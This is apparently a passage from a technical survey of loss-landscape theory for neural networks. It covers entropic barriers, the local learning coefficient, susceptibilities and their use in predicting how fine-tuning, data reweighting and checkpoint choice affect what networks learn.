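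However, the time over which the loss fluctuated was proportional to 1/T over four orders of magnitude, and the measured curvatures grew in proportion to T. In a fixed bowl, the curvature would not change with T, and neither would the fluctuation time, which depends only on the curvature. Jules and colleagues attribute the temperature dependence to the roughly exponential shape of the loss near a decision boundary. If the loss is e^(−x), its curvature at any point equals its value there, so hotter weights reach regions of higher loss and therefore higher curvature.

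If a valley's walls are exponential, curvature at the bottom is an unreliable basis for calculating entropic barriers. The relevant curvature is at the height the noise reaches, and it changes with temperature. The formula (T/2) ln g is reliable only if g is constant across the width over which the weights fluctuate.

### Do curvature measurements depend on how the weights are scaled?

A common objection to any argument from curvature is that the loss can have different curvatures at weight settings that compute the same function. For example, suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by ab and has loss ½(ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function, and both have zero loss. The largest curvature at these settings is a² + b², which is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. In networks of rectified linear units, multiplying one layer by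 a positive constant and dividing the next by the same constant can also change the curvature without changing the function. Laurent Dinh and colleagues used such rescalings in 2017 to show that a sharp minimum can generalise as well as a flat one.

Di Carlo and colleagues reply that they use curvature to predict how SGD moves, and SGD also depends on the scaling. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 is stable only where the curvature is below 40. Training is therefore stable near the first setting but unstable near the second, even though both settings compute the same function.

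More recent theory supports this reply. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) shows that the entropic term that SGD effectively adds to the loss breaks almost all of the loss's continuous symmetries. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) gives a condition for when such a symmetry breaks. In the two-weight example, this condition implies that the entropic term favours some of the equivalent settings over others, except where a and b receive updates of equal size. Training noise can therefore push weights along a direction in which the function does not change.

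Curvature does not directly measure what a network has learned. Wide ResNets contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall size of the weights before them, so halving those weights leaves the function unchanged but quadruples the curvature with respect to them. Halfway along a straight line between two perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, the vector is about 0.71 times as long, which alone would double the curvature. Some of the rise in curvature along a path could come from such changes in length. That part would still affect SGD, but it would not mean that the networks in the middle compute more fragile functions.

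### What happens at a lower learning rate

Developers usually fine-tune at a low learning rate. This helps preserve a behaviour protected by a loss barrier, because the weaker noise makes escape much slower. If entropic confinement protects the behaviour instead, a low learning rate can make it easier to lose.

Suppose new data tilt the valley floor so that the loss is 0.02 lower in the middle of a path than at one end. With the hundred steepening directions in the earlier example, the entropic penalty for reaching the middle is 0.069 at T = 0.001, so the weights tend to stay near the end. If a lower learning rate reduces the temperature to a tenth of that, the penalty falls to 0.0069, and the tilt can move the weights to the middle, provided the curvature does not rise too abruptly along the way.

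If the floor stays level, reducing the learning rate slows the weights down. Huang and Deng compare this to freezing. A large network that fits all its data may stop moving because its gradients have almost vanished, even without a barrier of either kind around it. Its stability during further training on the old data is therefore weak evidence about how it will respond to new data.

A low-loss path is equally weak evidence that fine-tuning will move the network. The path-finding method starts with both ends known, whereas SGD has only the local gradient and millions of other directions to move in. The method also uses the original training loss, and new data can raise the loss along the path or make it slope down toward either end. In the experiments by Draxler and colleagues, any two ResNets or DenseNets had at most 70 per cent of their test errors in common. Fine-tuning on images that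 only one end classifies correctly would tend to make the loss slope down toward that end, but the original loss along the path doesn't show how steep the slope would be.

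## Counting nearby solutions with the local learning coefficient

The image-classifier experiments relied mainly on curvature, which depends on how the weights are scaled and on how far noise pushes the weights up the valley walls. The rule that each direction adds −½ ln h to a minimum's entropy also fails in directions where the curvature h is zero. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the room around a solution in a way meant to avoid these problems. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models where many weight settings can compute the same function, including neural networks.

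### The volume law

Choose a minimum of the loss and a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, define λ as the exponent in

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

which holds as ε approaches zero, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

For a single weight w with loss w², the settings within the tolerance ε run from −√ε to √ε, so λ = ½. If the loss is w⁴, they run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range a hundredfold but the second only tenfold. A smaller λ therefore means that more settings near the minimum stay within the tolerance as it shrinks.

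An ordinary bowl in d directions has λ = d/2, regardless of its curvatures, and a direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. Rescaling the weights does not change λ either. For example, the loss ½(ab − 1)² from the previous section has a curvature of 2 at one minimum and about 100 at another that computes the same function, but λ is ½ at both.

However, λ describes how fast the volume shrinks, not how large the volume is. The two ten-dimensional basins in the first section both have λ = 5, although one has 10¹⁰ times the volume of the other at every tolerance.

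### Heat capacity and free energy

At temperature T, the weights mostly stay where the loss is within about T of its minimum, L(w\*). The volume of that region is proportional to T^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient, so the partition function is proportional to exp(−L(w\*)/T) × T^λ. Differentiating its logarithm shows that the average loss is λT above the minimum. λ is therefore the heat capacity at low temperature, as Furman and Lau note. For example, the average loss is T/2 above the minimum when the loss is w², and T/4 above it when the loss is w⁴.

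When the loss is an average over n examples, the temperature is 1/(nβ), and

−ln Z ≈ nβL(w\*) + λ ln(nβ).

The left side is the free energy divided by the temperature. With β = 1, this is Watanabe's free-energy formula, nL + λ ln n. The first term grows faster with the amount of data, n, than the second, so as n increases, the solution with the most probability can change from one with a small λ to one with a lower loss and a larger λ.

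The formula omits terms that stay constant as n grows, and these can matter. In the two-basin example, λ is the same for both basins, so the formula always gives the deeper one more probability. The preference for the wide basin at higher temperatures came entirely from the constant term, 23.03.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a network small enough to analyse exactly. Superposition means representing more features than there are hidden units. The network compresses six features into two hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. Its output is

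ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, W is a table of two rows and six columns, and b contains six biases, for a total of 18 weights. Each input x contains only one feature, with a random strength between 0 and 1.

Each column of W represents one feature as an arrow in a plane. In a solution called the 6-gon, the arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network ignores the sixth feature.

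At both solutions, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together has no effect, which leaves 17 such directions for the 6-gon, so λ = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary freely. That removes three more directions, so λ = 7. The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874 and the 6-gon a loss of 0.04819, which gives these values of nβL + λ ln(nβ):

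| nβ | 5-gon | 6-gon |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 |

The lower value has more probability, so the preference should change near nβ = 445.

Chen and colleagues checked this by sampling the ordinary Bayesian posterior (β = 1) for ten datasets at each of several sizes and counting the corners of the resulting shapes. The change occurred between 600 and 700 examples. Part of the difference from the prediction comes from the prior, which favours small weights and therefore penalises the 6-gon, whose arrows are longer. Including the prior adds 2.75 to the 6-gon's disadvantage and moves the predicted change to 601 examples.

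The paper's normalisation is inconsistent, because its probability model uses half the squared error while the losses in the table use the full squared error. Halving the losses would move the predicted change to about 1,010 without the prior term and 1,320 with it. The observed range fits the full squared error, so the factor of one half was probably missing from the sampling as well. The close match to 601 may also be partly luck, because the calculation omits the effect of curvature on the constant term.

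### What SGD did instead

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near solutions with only four corners. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. These plateaus matched solutions the theory had identified. In this respect, SGD followed the Bayesian pattern of moving from high loss and small λ to low loss and large λ.

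But no observed SGD run moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although with 1,000 examples the 6-gon is about 1,700 times more probable under the formula, including the prior term. Some runs instead moved from the 5-gon to a variant that always outputs 1/12 for the ignored feature. This variant has a loss of 0.06180 and λ = 8.5, and under the same formula it is not the most probable of the three solutions at any realistic dataset size.

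Chen and colleagues suggest that a loss barrier or a long distance may separate the 5-gon from the 6-gon. Another obstacle seems to follow from the network's equations. If the ignored feature's arrow is very short and its bias is negative, its output unit is off for every training example. No example then produces a gradient for that arrow or bias, so SGD cannot move them, even through gradient noise, while a posterior sampler can change them freely. The deep linear network had a similar problem with features it had not learned.

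The paper proposes that every transition during SGD training has a Bayesian counterpart, but not the reverse. The evidence supports this for most of the recorded transitions and is inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is true, it would not let us use the Bayesian formula to predict where SGD will stop.

### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for most networks, so researchers estimate it from the average rise in loss around a trained solution w\*:

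λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w\*)).

This is the average rise divided by the temperature. The average E runs over weights drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

The second term acts as a spring of strength γ that keeps the weights near w\*, so that they do not wander into other basins. The sampler is a form of Langevin dynamics. At each step it estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and changes the weights by

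−(η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + random noise of variance η,

where η is the step size.

Watanabe recommends β = 1/ln n. At that temperature, the total loss over n examples rises by λ ln n on average, which equals the second term in the free-energy formula. The average total loss therefore estimates the free energy.

Furman and Lau tested the method on deep linear networks, for which a 2024 theorem gives the true learning coefficient, and the estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. They also compared it with a slower sampler that calculates full gradients in small nonlinear networks, and the two agreed almost exactly on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

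Language models require sampling at much higher temperatures than Watanabe recommends. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, with 100 or 200 sampling steps per chain. For a dataset of a million examples, Watanabe's recommendation would give nβ ≈ 72,000, so their sampler ran more than two thousand times hotter. They report that the recommended setting did not give stable estimates.

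The spring also lowers the result. For a direction of curvature h, the estimator gives

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

instead of ½. With the Pythia settings, a curvature of 10 counts for only ¼ and a curvature of 1 for less than 0.05. The two equivalent minima of ½(ab − 1)² would give about 0.08 and 0.45, although λ is ½ at both. Furman and Lau found that the estimate was unaffected by such rescaling only with suitable preconditioning, which adjusts the sampler's steps to the scale of each weight.

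This may help explain why Urdshals and colleagues obtained values in the hundreds for models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They call these values unrealistic and recommend comparing only estimates made with the same settings on the same model.

### Scanning the temperature

Even a perfect sampler can give different readings at different temperatures. Suppose the loss is

L(w) = aw² + w⁴,

where a is a small positive number. Close to the minimum, aw² is the larger term and the valley looks like w². Farther out, w⁴ takes over. The two terms are equal at w² = a, where the loss is 2a². The estimate therefore moves from ½ to ¼ as the temperature rises past about a². With a = 0.1, and no spring, the readings are:

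| Temperature | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.27 |

The strict definition gives λ = ½ for any positive a, however small. But if a is 0.001, a sampler must run at a temperature well below 0.000001 to detect this. The reading of ¼ then better describes how the network responds to any larger disturbance. Scanning over temperature probes the landscape at different scales, and a single reading is hard to interpret without its temperature.

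At some minima, the estimate approaches the true value extremely slowly as the temperature falls. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) analyzes L = u²v², which has λ = ½ and a logarithmic factor in its volume law. With a spring that allows each weight to move by about 2, the estimate is 0.43 at nβ = 10,000. Cai's formula implies that cooling by another factor of 10,000 would raise it only to about 0.46.

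In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) describe β as a "resolution dial" for language models. They break the training data into patterns of different strengths, such as common and rare pairs of words, and prove that, under certain assumptions, the estimator is insensitive to removing the weakest patterns. Raising β makes the estimator sensitive to more of the rare patterns.

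One of the theorem's assumptions is that no curvature near the solution exceeds γ/(nβ). The paper's settings for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights are nβ = 10 and γ = 300, which makes the limit 30. The paper reports finding no published curvatures for large transformers, but it cites a value of 150 for an image classifier with only 270,000 weights. The theorem therefore gives a plausible account of what temperature does, but it does not show that this account holds for the models it is meant to describe.

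*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a higher nβ, meaning a lower temperature, keeps the samples closer to the solution and reduces bias, but the weights move less and the estimate becomes noisier. If nβ is too low, the weights can cross into another basin.

Some researchers estimate λ from the average loss at several temperatures. The average loss is about L(w\*) + λT, so plotting it against temperature gives a line with slope λ, and they don't need to know L(w\*). But the plot bends if λ̂ changes with scale, as it does for aw² + w⁴. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) therefore fits a curve and takes its slope at one temperature. This accounts for the bend, but researchers still have to choose the temperature.

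### Stages in the training of transformers

Many applications of λ follow one network through training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. They smoothed each curve, marked the points where it levelled off, and treated the intervals between them as stages. They looked for changes in what each network had learned only after defining these stages.

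A language model with about 3 million weights went through five stages. It first learned which words often follow each other, then common longer phrases. During the third and fourth stages it formed a circuit that continues repeated text. The circuit uses attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text. Some heads record which word came before each position. Others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

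The second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to fit a linear relationship from examples in its input. It first made the best guess possible without using those examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kind of inputs used in training. In this network, measures based on curvature did not show the clear boundaries between these stages that λ did. Training runs with different random seeds went through similar stages.

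George Wang and colleagues later applied a refined version of λ to individual attention heads to track how the heads specialised. Such measurements can show where in a network a change occurs, whereas an estimate for all the weights gives only the change's total effect.

The 2024 paper's title says that degeneracy, the freedom to change weights without raising the loss, "drives" development. The evidence shows only that changes in λ̂ coincided with most of the changes in behaviour. Learning a new circuit could change the landscape around the weights, rather than the other way round. The result is still useful, because a measurement that contains no information about attention heads picked out the periods when particular heads formed.

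### Compression as an outside check

A solution with a small λ should tolerate less precise weights. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Models with a larger λ̂ needed more values. The relationship was almost linear over part of training (R² = 0.98), although the fits left out some checkpoints.

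This is good evidence that the estimates contain real information, because the rounding test does not use a sampler. But both quantities mostly rose during training, and any two quantities that rise smoothly together will be strongly correlated. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that plotting the rounding results against training time gives similar curves. A more demanding test would compare different models with the same loss and amount of training.

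The theory does not predict the size of the effect. It gives the number of bits needed per weight as approximately

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of weights and ε the tolerated rise in loss. For λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, this is less than a ten-millionth of a bit. Even the largest possible λ, d/2, would give only half a bit. The constant terms that the formula omits must therefore account for nearly all the precision the models needed. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values plotted in the experiment.

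The estimate λ̂ was a less reliable guide to other kinds of damage than to rounding. When the researchers added random noise in proportion to the size of each weight, models with a larger λ̂ mostly tolerated less of it. When the noise was the same size for every weight, the pattern was more complicated, probably because the weights changed in size during training. The researchers also removed attention heads at random and retrained the model, but the results were too irregular to compare with λ̂.

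### Noise from small batches

λ can also be calculated from fluctuations, in the same way as a heat capacity:

λ̂ = (nβ)² Var(L).

This version does not use L(w\*), which helps when the network has not reached a minimum. However, evaluating the loss on a small batch adds noise, and the formula multiplies the variance of that noise by (nβ)².

In one of Cai's tests, nβ was 10,000 and each loss was the average of 64 noisy measurements, each with a standard deviation of 0.002. The noise added 6.25 to an estimate that should have been about 0.55. To correct for this, Cai measures the loss on several independent batches without changing the weights. The spread among those measurements must come from the batches, so Cai subtracts it. The correction reduced the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58.

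Cai then followed five networks that classified handwritten digits. The averages were:

| Epoch | Estimate from average loss | Estimate from variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

At epoch 40, batch noise accounted for 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance. The corrected estimate falls and then rises in all five networks, but without the correction it appears to fall throughout training. Ignoring batch noise can therefore reverse the apparent direction of a change.

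The correction removes the noise that small batches add to the measured losses, but not the noise they add to the gradients that move the sampler. The size of the late rise also depended on the strength of the spring. With the tightest of the four springs Cai tried, the rise averaged only 5.5, and one of the five networks did not show it. Cai therefore treats the result as a measurement at a particular scale rather than as λ itself.

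### Estimates away from a minimum

The definition of λ requires a minimum, but networks rarely stop at one, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually still on a slope. The sampler then finds lower losses downhill, which can make the estimate negative, as in the first row of Cai's table. For a straight slope of steepness g, Cai's formulas give −(nβ)²g²/γ for the estimate from the average loss and +(nβ)²g²/γ for the estimate from the variance. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a slope of 1 contributes −3 to the first estimate and +3 to the second, and a slope of 10 contributes −300 and +300. A large disagreement between the two estimates is therefore a sign that the network may still be moving downhill.

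Hoogland and colleagues reply that a strong enough spring gave stable estimates throughout training. Those estimates could still be inaccurate, because a stronger spring also hides more of the landscape. Chen and Murfet reply on theoretical grounds that a network may be at a minimum of a simpler loss, one that covers only the patterns it has already learned, even though the full loss still slopes toward patterns it has not. If the estimator cannot detect those weaker patterns, it measures λ for the simpler loss. They present this as a partial explanation and do not show that real checkpoints are minima of such a loss.

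Sampling errors are harder to rule out. According to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), the sampler is not guaranteed to converge, and choosing its settings can take a lot of work. The paper provides exact values of λ for any polynomial in two variables, which researchers can use as test cases. Passing these tests would not rule out sampling errors in large models. In the Langevin rule above, a flat direction takes roughly 2/(ηγ) steps to settle. With γ = 300 and a step size of 0.00001, one of the two step sizes Chen and Murfet mention for Pythia, this is about 670 steps, but their chains had only 100.

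### From Bayesian learning to SGD

*Math for AI safety (2026)* states that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. The free-energy formula describes how probability is distributed after unlimited sampling, whereas SGD follows one path for a limited time with uneven noise.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) partly closes this gap. It studies noisy training with a small learning rate along the bottom of a loss landscape, and finds a pull from regions with fewer free directions toward regions with more. The pull grows without limit near the regions with more free directions. This pull resembles the entropic force on the image classifiers, and it shows that a preference for small λ can arise from the motion itself, not only in the long run. But the noise added in Langevin dynamics never vanishes, while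 SGD's noise does vanish when a network fits every example exactly.

In the experiments with SGD, λ̂ often changes when a network learns something new. This makes it useful for monitoring training, even if the Bayesian formula cannot predict which solution SGD will find.

### A small λ and new training data

The superposition model also shows why λ is a poor guide to how easily fine-tuning changes a network's weights. The 5-gon has a smaller λ than the 6-gon, partly because its unused arrow and bias are free to vary. But if that arrow is very short and its bias is negative, fine-tuning on examples of the sixth feature alone produces no gradient for any weight, so the network never learns the feature.

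Solutions with the same λ can also behave very differently. The 6-gon and the variant of the 5-gon that SGD sometimes reached both have λ = 8.5, but only the 6-gon represents all six features. Predicting the effect of fine-tuning also requires the slope of the new loss, which susceptibilities take into account.

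## Predicting how a model responds to new training data

Fine-tuning changes a model's training data and therefore its loss. If the loss on the original data is L and a share h of the examples comes from a new source with loss L′, the total loss is (1 − h)L + hL′, or L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. Physicists have a general formula for how a system at a fixed temperature responds to a small change in its energy, and it applies here when h is small.

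### The linear-response formula

Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a particular set of questions. Its average under the Gibbs distribution is

⟨φ⟩ = ∫ φ exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) dw / ∫ exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) dw.

A small increase in h changes both integrals. At h = 0, the change in the top one contributes −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ to the rate at which the average moves, and the change in the bottom one contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Together they give

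d⟨φ⟩/dh = −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL).

The covariance, ⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩, measures how much φ and ΔL vary together as the weights fluctuate. Dividing the rate by nβ gives the susceptibility, χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL). A researcher can estimate χ without training on the new data, by sampling weights near the trained model and evaluating the new data's loss at each sample.

As an example, take two weights, a and b, with the loss

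L = ½[100(a − b)² + (a + b)²].

The old data constrain the difference between the weights tightly and their sum loosely. At nβ = 100, the variance of a is 0.002525 and its covariance with b is 0.002475. Suppose the new data only push a upward, so that ΔL = −a. The formula gives rates of increase of 0.2525 for the average of a and 0.2475 for the average of b. At h = 0.1, both averages have risen by about 0.025. The average of b rises even though the new term does not contain b, because the old data allow little change in the difference between the weights.

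The formula predicts no change in the old loss, because L is symmetric around its minimum and so has zero covariance with a. The old loss actually rises by about 0.0013 at h = 0.1, but this rise is proportional to h², so the first-order formula misses it. A model can therefore forget some of what it learned even when the susceptibility of the old loss is zero.

The sampler's spring lowers these estimates, as it does for λ. With the Pythia settings from the previous section, it would reduce the measured response of b from 0.2475 to 0.039.

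### When the prediction fails

We can't tell from a measurement at h = 0 whether the basin will still exist at larger h. Suppose a single weight w has the loss ¼w⁴ − ½w², which has minima at −1 and 1, and the new data add hw. If the network starts at w = 1 at very low temperature, linear response predicts that the minimum moves left at a rate of ½ per unit of h.

| h | Predicted minimum | Actual minimum |
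|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | −1.16 |

The right-hand minimum disappears at h ≈ 0.385, and the weight then moves downhill to the other side. Measuring the susceptibility again as h increases would give some warning, because the basin flattens before it vanishes. By h = 0.38 the susceptibility is about ten times its starting value.

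Linear response can also fail when both basins survive. In the two-basin landscape from the first section, the basins are equally probable at T = 0.01. Suppose new data raise the loss throughout basin A by h and leave B unchanged. B's probability initially grows at a rate of 25 per unit of h. The formula extends that rate to h = 0.05 and predicts a probability of 1.75, which is impossible; the true value is 0.993. A sampler that stays near one trained model instead predicts no movement between the basins, because it never visits the other one.

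These limits matter for fine-tuning because h is rarely small. Developers often train on the new data alone, which corresponds to h = 1. The formula also describes equilibrium, while a short fine-tuning run may stop long before the weights reach it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether susceptibilities predict anything useful about real training.

### Reweighting data to build or prevent a circuit

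Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the formula in reverse. They start from a change they want inside the network and calculate which training data would produce it. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each quantity of interest and a column for each item of training data. Apart from a constant factor, a small reweighting dh changes the quantities by χ dh. For a desired change dμ, the smallest suitable reweighting is

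dh = χ†dμ,

where χ† is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square. If no combination of the available data can produce the change, the formula gives the reweighting that comes closest.

Their first experiment used the previous section's language model, which has about 3 million weights and induction heads that learn to continue repeated text. For each token (a word or part of a word), they measured the susceptibility of each of the model's 16 attention heads. Here φ is the loss when only one head's weights vary and the rest stay fixed. The second-strongest pattern in the resulting matrix, which accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation, linked repeated phrases to the induction circuit.

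Wang and Murfet then trained new models from scratch, four at each setting, multiplying the loss on the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and were stronger. The models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, while the unmodified models usually had one.

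The results all went in the predicted direction, even though a weight of 0 or 4 is a large change. But a model that is never trained to predict repeated phrases is unlikely to form a circuit for them anyway, and simply picking out repeated pairs of tokens might have worked as well. Suppressing the circuit also changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Every reweighted model had a higher loss on the original data than the unmodified ones. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model once.

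### Choosing between algorithms that fit equally well

In a harder test, small transformers classified sequences of up to 40 brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, since a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that compares counts accepts them.

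Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the Bayesian free-energy formula favours the solution with the smaller local learning coefficient λ. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise λ for one solution more than for the other. They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training sequences, averaged them over three networks for each rule, and took the difference between the two rules' averages. Their derivation of this method assumes that the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large overall, but their general formula shows that equal overall size is enough.

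The sequences at one extreme were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. At the other extreme, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two, and closing brackets outnumbered opening ones for most of the sequence. Wang and Murfet generated thousands more sequences of each kind. They replaced about a third of the incorrect examples in the training data with sequences of the first kind or, in a separate dataset, about two thirds with sequences of the second. Both rules still classified every example correctly. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset.

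| Training data | Predicted to favour | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested sequences | Counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | Nesting | 0.497 |

All 100 networks learned to count when the training data included extra almost-nested sequences, even though nothing in the new data contradicted the nesting rule.

The explanation in terms of λ held up only for the almost-nested data, which raised the estimated λ of networks that checked nesting and barely affected the others, as predicted. The almost-equal data should have raised the estimated λ of networks that counted, but lowered it for all the networks, most of all for those that checked nesting. This still favored nesting over counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

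The argument also assumes that SGD tends to find solutions that have high probability under the Bayesian posterior, which the paper describes as a hypothesis. Both experiments used susceptibilities measured in finished networks to choose data for new networks that started from random weights. The results show that the measurements contain information about which solution will form, but the experiments did not test how a finished network would respond to fine-tuning on the same data.

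### Predictions for physical data

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) compared susceptibilities with simpler measures in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16 × 16 grids of occupied and empty sites. They kept only grids that percolate, meaning that an unbroken cluster of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. Here h is the probability that a site was occupied before this selection, and it ranged from 0.35 to 0.6.

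The susceptibility of the whole loss to h showed only that the model had learned the middle of the range of h first. Hitchcock and colleagues therefore isolated the part that came from critical sites, which must be occupied for the cluster to reach the top. This part was largest at low h, so they predicted that models would learn percolation faster from sparser grids. As predicted, new models trained mostly on sparse grids learned to generate tall clusters sooner than those trained mostly on dense ones. The loss and the size of its gradient indicated this choice less clearly than the critical-site susceptibility did. The overlap between the gradient for each value of h and the gradient at critical sites was clearer than either, though not as clear as the susceptibility, and it takes much less compute.

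In their second experiment, a transformer predicted the motion of particles in a box. This system has no natural h, so they created one by giving each state x a weight of exp(hψ(x)), where ψ is the total force of all collisions in that state. The susceptibility is then

χ = −Cov(φ, C(w)),

where C(w) is the covariance, across the data, between ψ and the model's loss on each state. Early in training, χ for the attention heads was positive, so more collisions in the data would have raised their expected loss. It turned negative just as the model's errors on colliding particles fell sharply. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat throughout.

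The change of sign matters for fine-tuning because the same new data can have opposite effects on two checkpoints of one model, so a susceptibility from one checkpoint may not apply to a later one. Hitchcock and colleagues tested only two simulated systems and did not systematically vary the sampler's settings.

### Choosing a checkpoint that will adapt well

Developers often have to choose a starting point before they know what data it will later learn from. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose comparing checkpoints by their downstream free energy,

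F = −ln ∫ exp(−mK₁(w)) φ(w) dw.

Here m is the number of examples in the new task, K₁ is the test loss on that task, φ is now the prior over weights, and the integral covers only weights near the checkpoint w\*. F is low if many nearby weight settings do well on the new task. For large m, F is approximately mK₁ + λ₁ ln m, where K₁ is taken at its lowest value near w\* and λ₁ is the local learning coefficient for the new task.

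Calculating F requires the new data. Munn and Wei therefore prove an upper bound that depends on the checkpoint only through its pretraining loss K₀ and its pretraining coefficient λ₀:

K₁ + λ₁(ln m)/m ≤ MK₀ + D + λ₀(ln m)/m.

M is the largest ratio of an example's probability in the new data to its probability in the old data. D is the same for every checkpoint. The bound assumes that λ₁ is no larger than λ₀.

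By this criterion, the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss is not always the best. Suppose M = 2, and checkpoint A has a loss 0.05 higher than checkpoint B but a λ₀ 100 lower. Then A is better for new datasets of up to about 9,100 examples, and B for larger ones.

For checkpoints with the same pretraining loss, the proxy is the average total loss over nearby weights at Watanabe's recommended temperature. Munn and Wei tested it on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers. They trained the network on 64 classes of small photographs, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum, then fine-tuned it on 20 other classes. One version of the fine-tuning used all 20 classes with hundreds of images each, and the other used five classes with five images each. They compared the proxy with two existing measures, neural collapse (how tightly a network clusters images of the same class)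 and geometric complexity (how sharply its internal features vary with the input).

| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with accuracy, 20 classes | Correlation with accuracy, 5 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.820 | −0.890 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.767 | −0.443 |
| Neural collapse | −0.632 | −0.188 |

Checkpoints with lower free energy tended to have higher accuracy, but free energy was a much better predictor than the other measures only when there was little new data. Experiments with another type of network and another set of images gave similar results. The pretraining loss was little help in choosing between these checkpoints because it often ended at nearly the same value.

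The correlations are better evidence than the theorem. Munn and Wei note that if a model is trained only on horses and then has to classify cars, M is infinite and the bound is vacuous. The old and new classes in their experiments do not overlap either, so the bound does not seem to cover those experiments. But the correlations come from varying a few training settings, which could affect free energy and adaptability separately.

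Munn and Wei discarded the old output layer before fine-tuning and measured accuracy only on the new classes, so their results show which checkpoints learned those classes well but not how much performance they lost on the old ones.

### Longer pretraining and greater sensitivity

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) mainly studies forgetting. Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was 3 per cent worse at following instructions and 2 per cent worse on a set of science questions. They did not see this reversal in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

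Springer and colleagues looked for the cause in models with 15 to 90 million weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the damage grew steadily with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but eventually the extra damage outweighs the improvement. Choosing the best learning rate for each new task removed the problem in some cases but not others.

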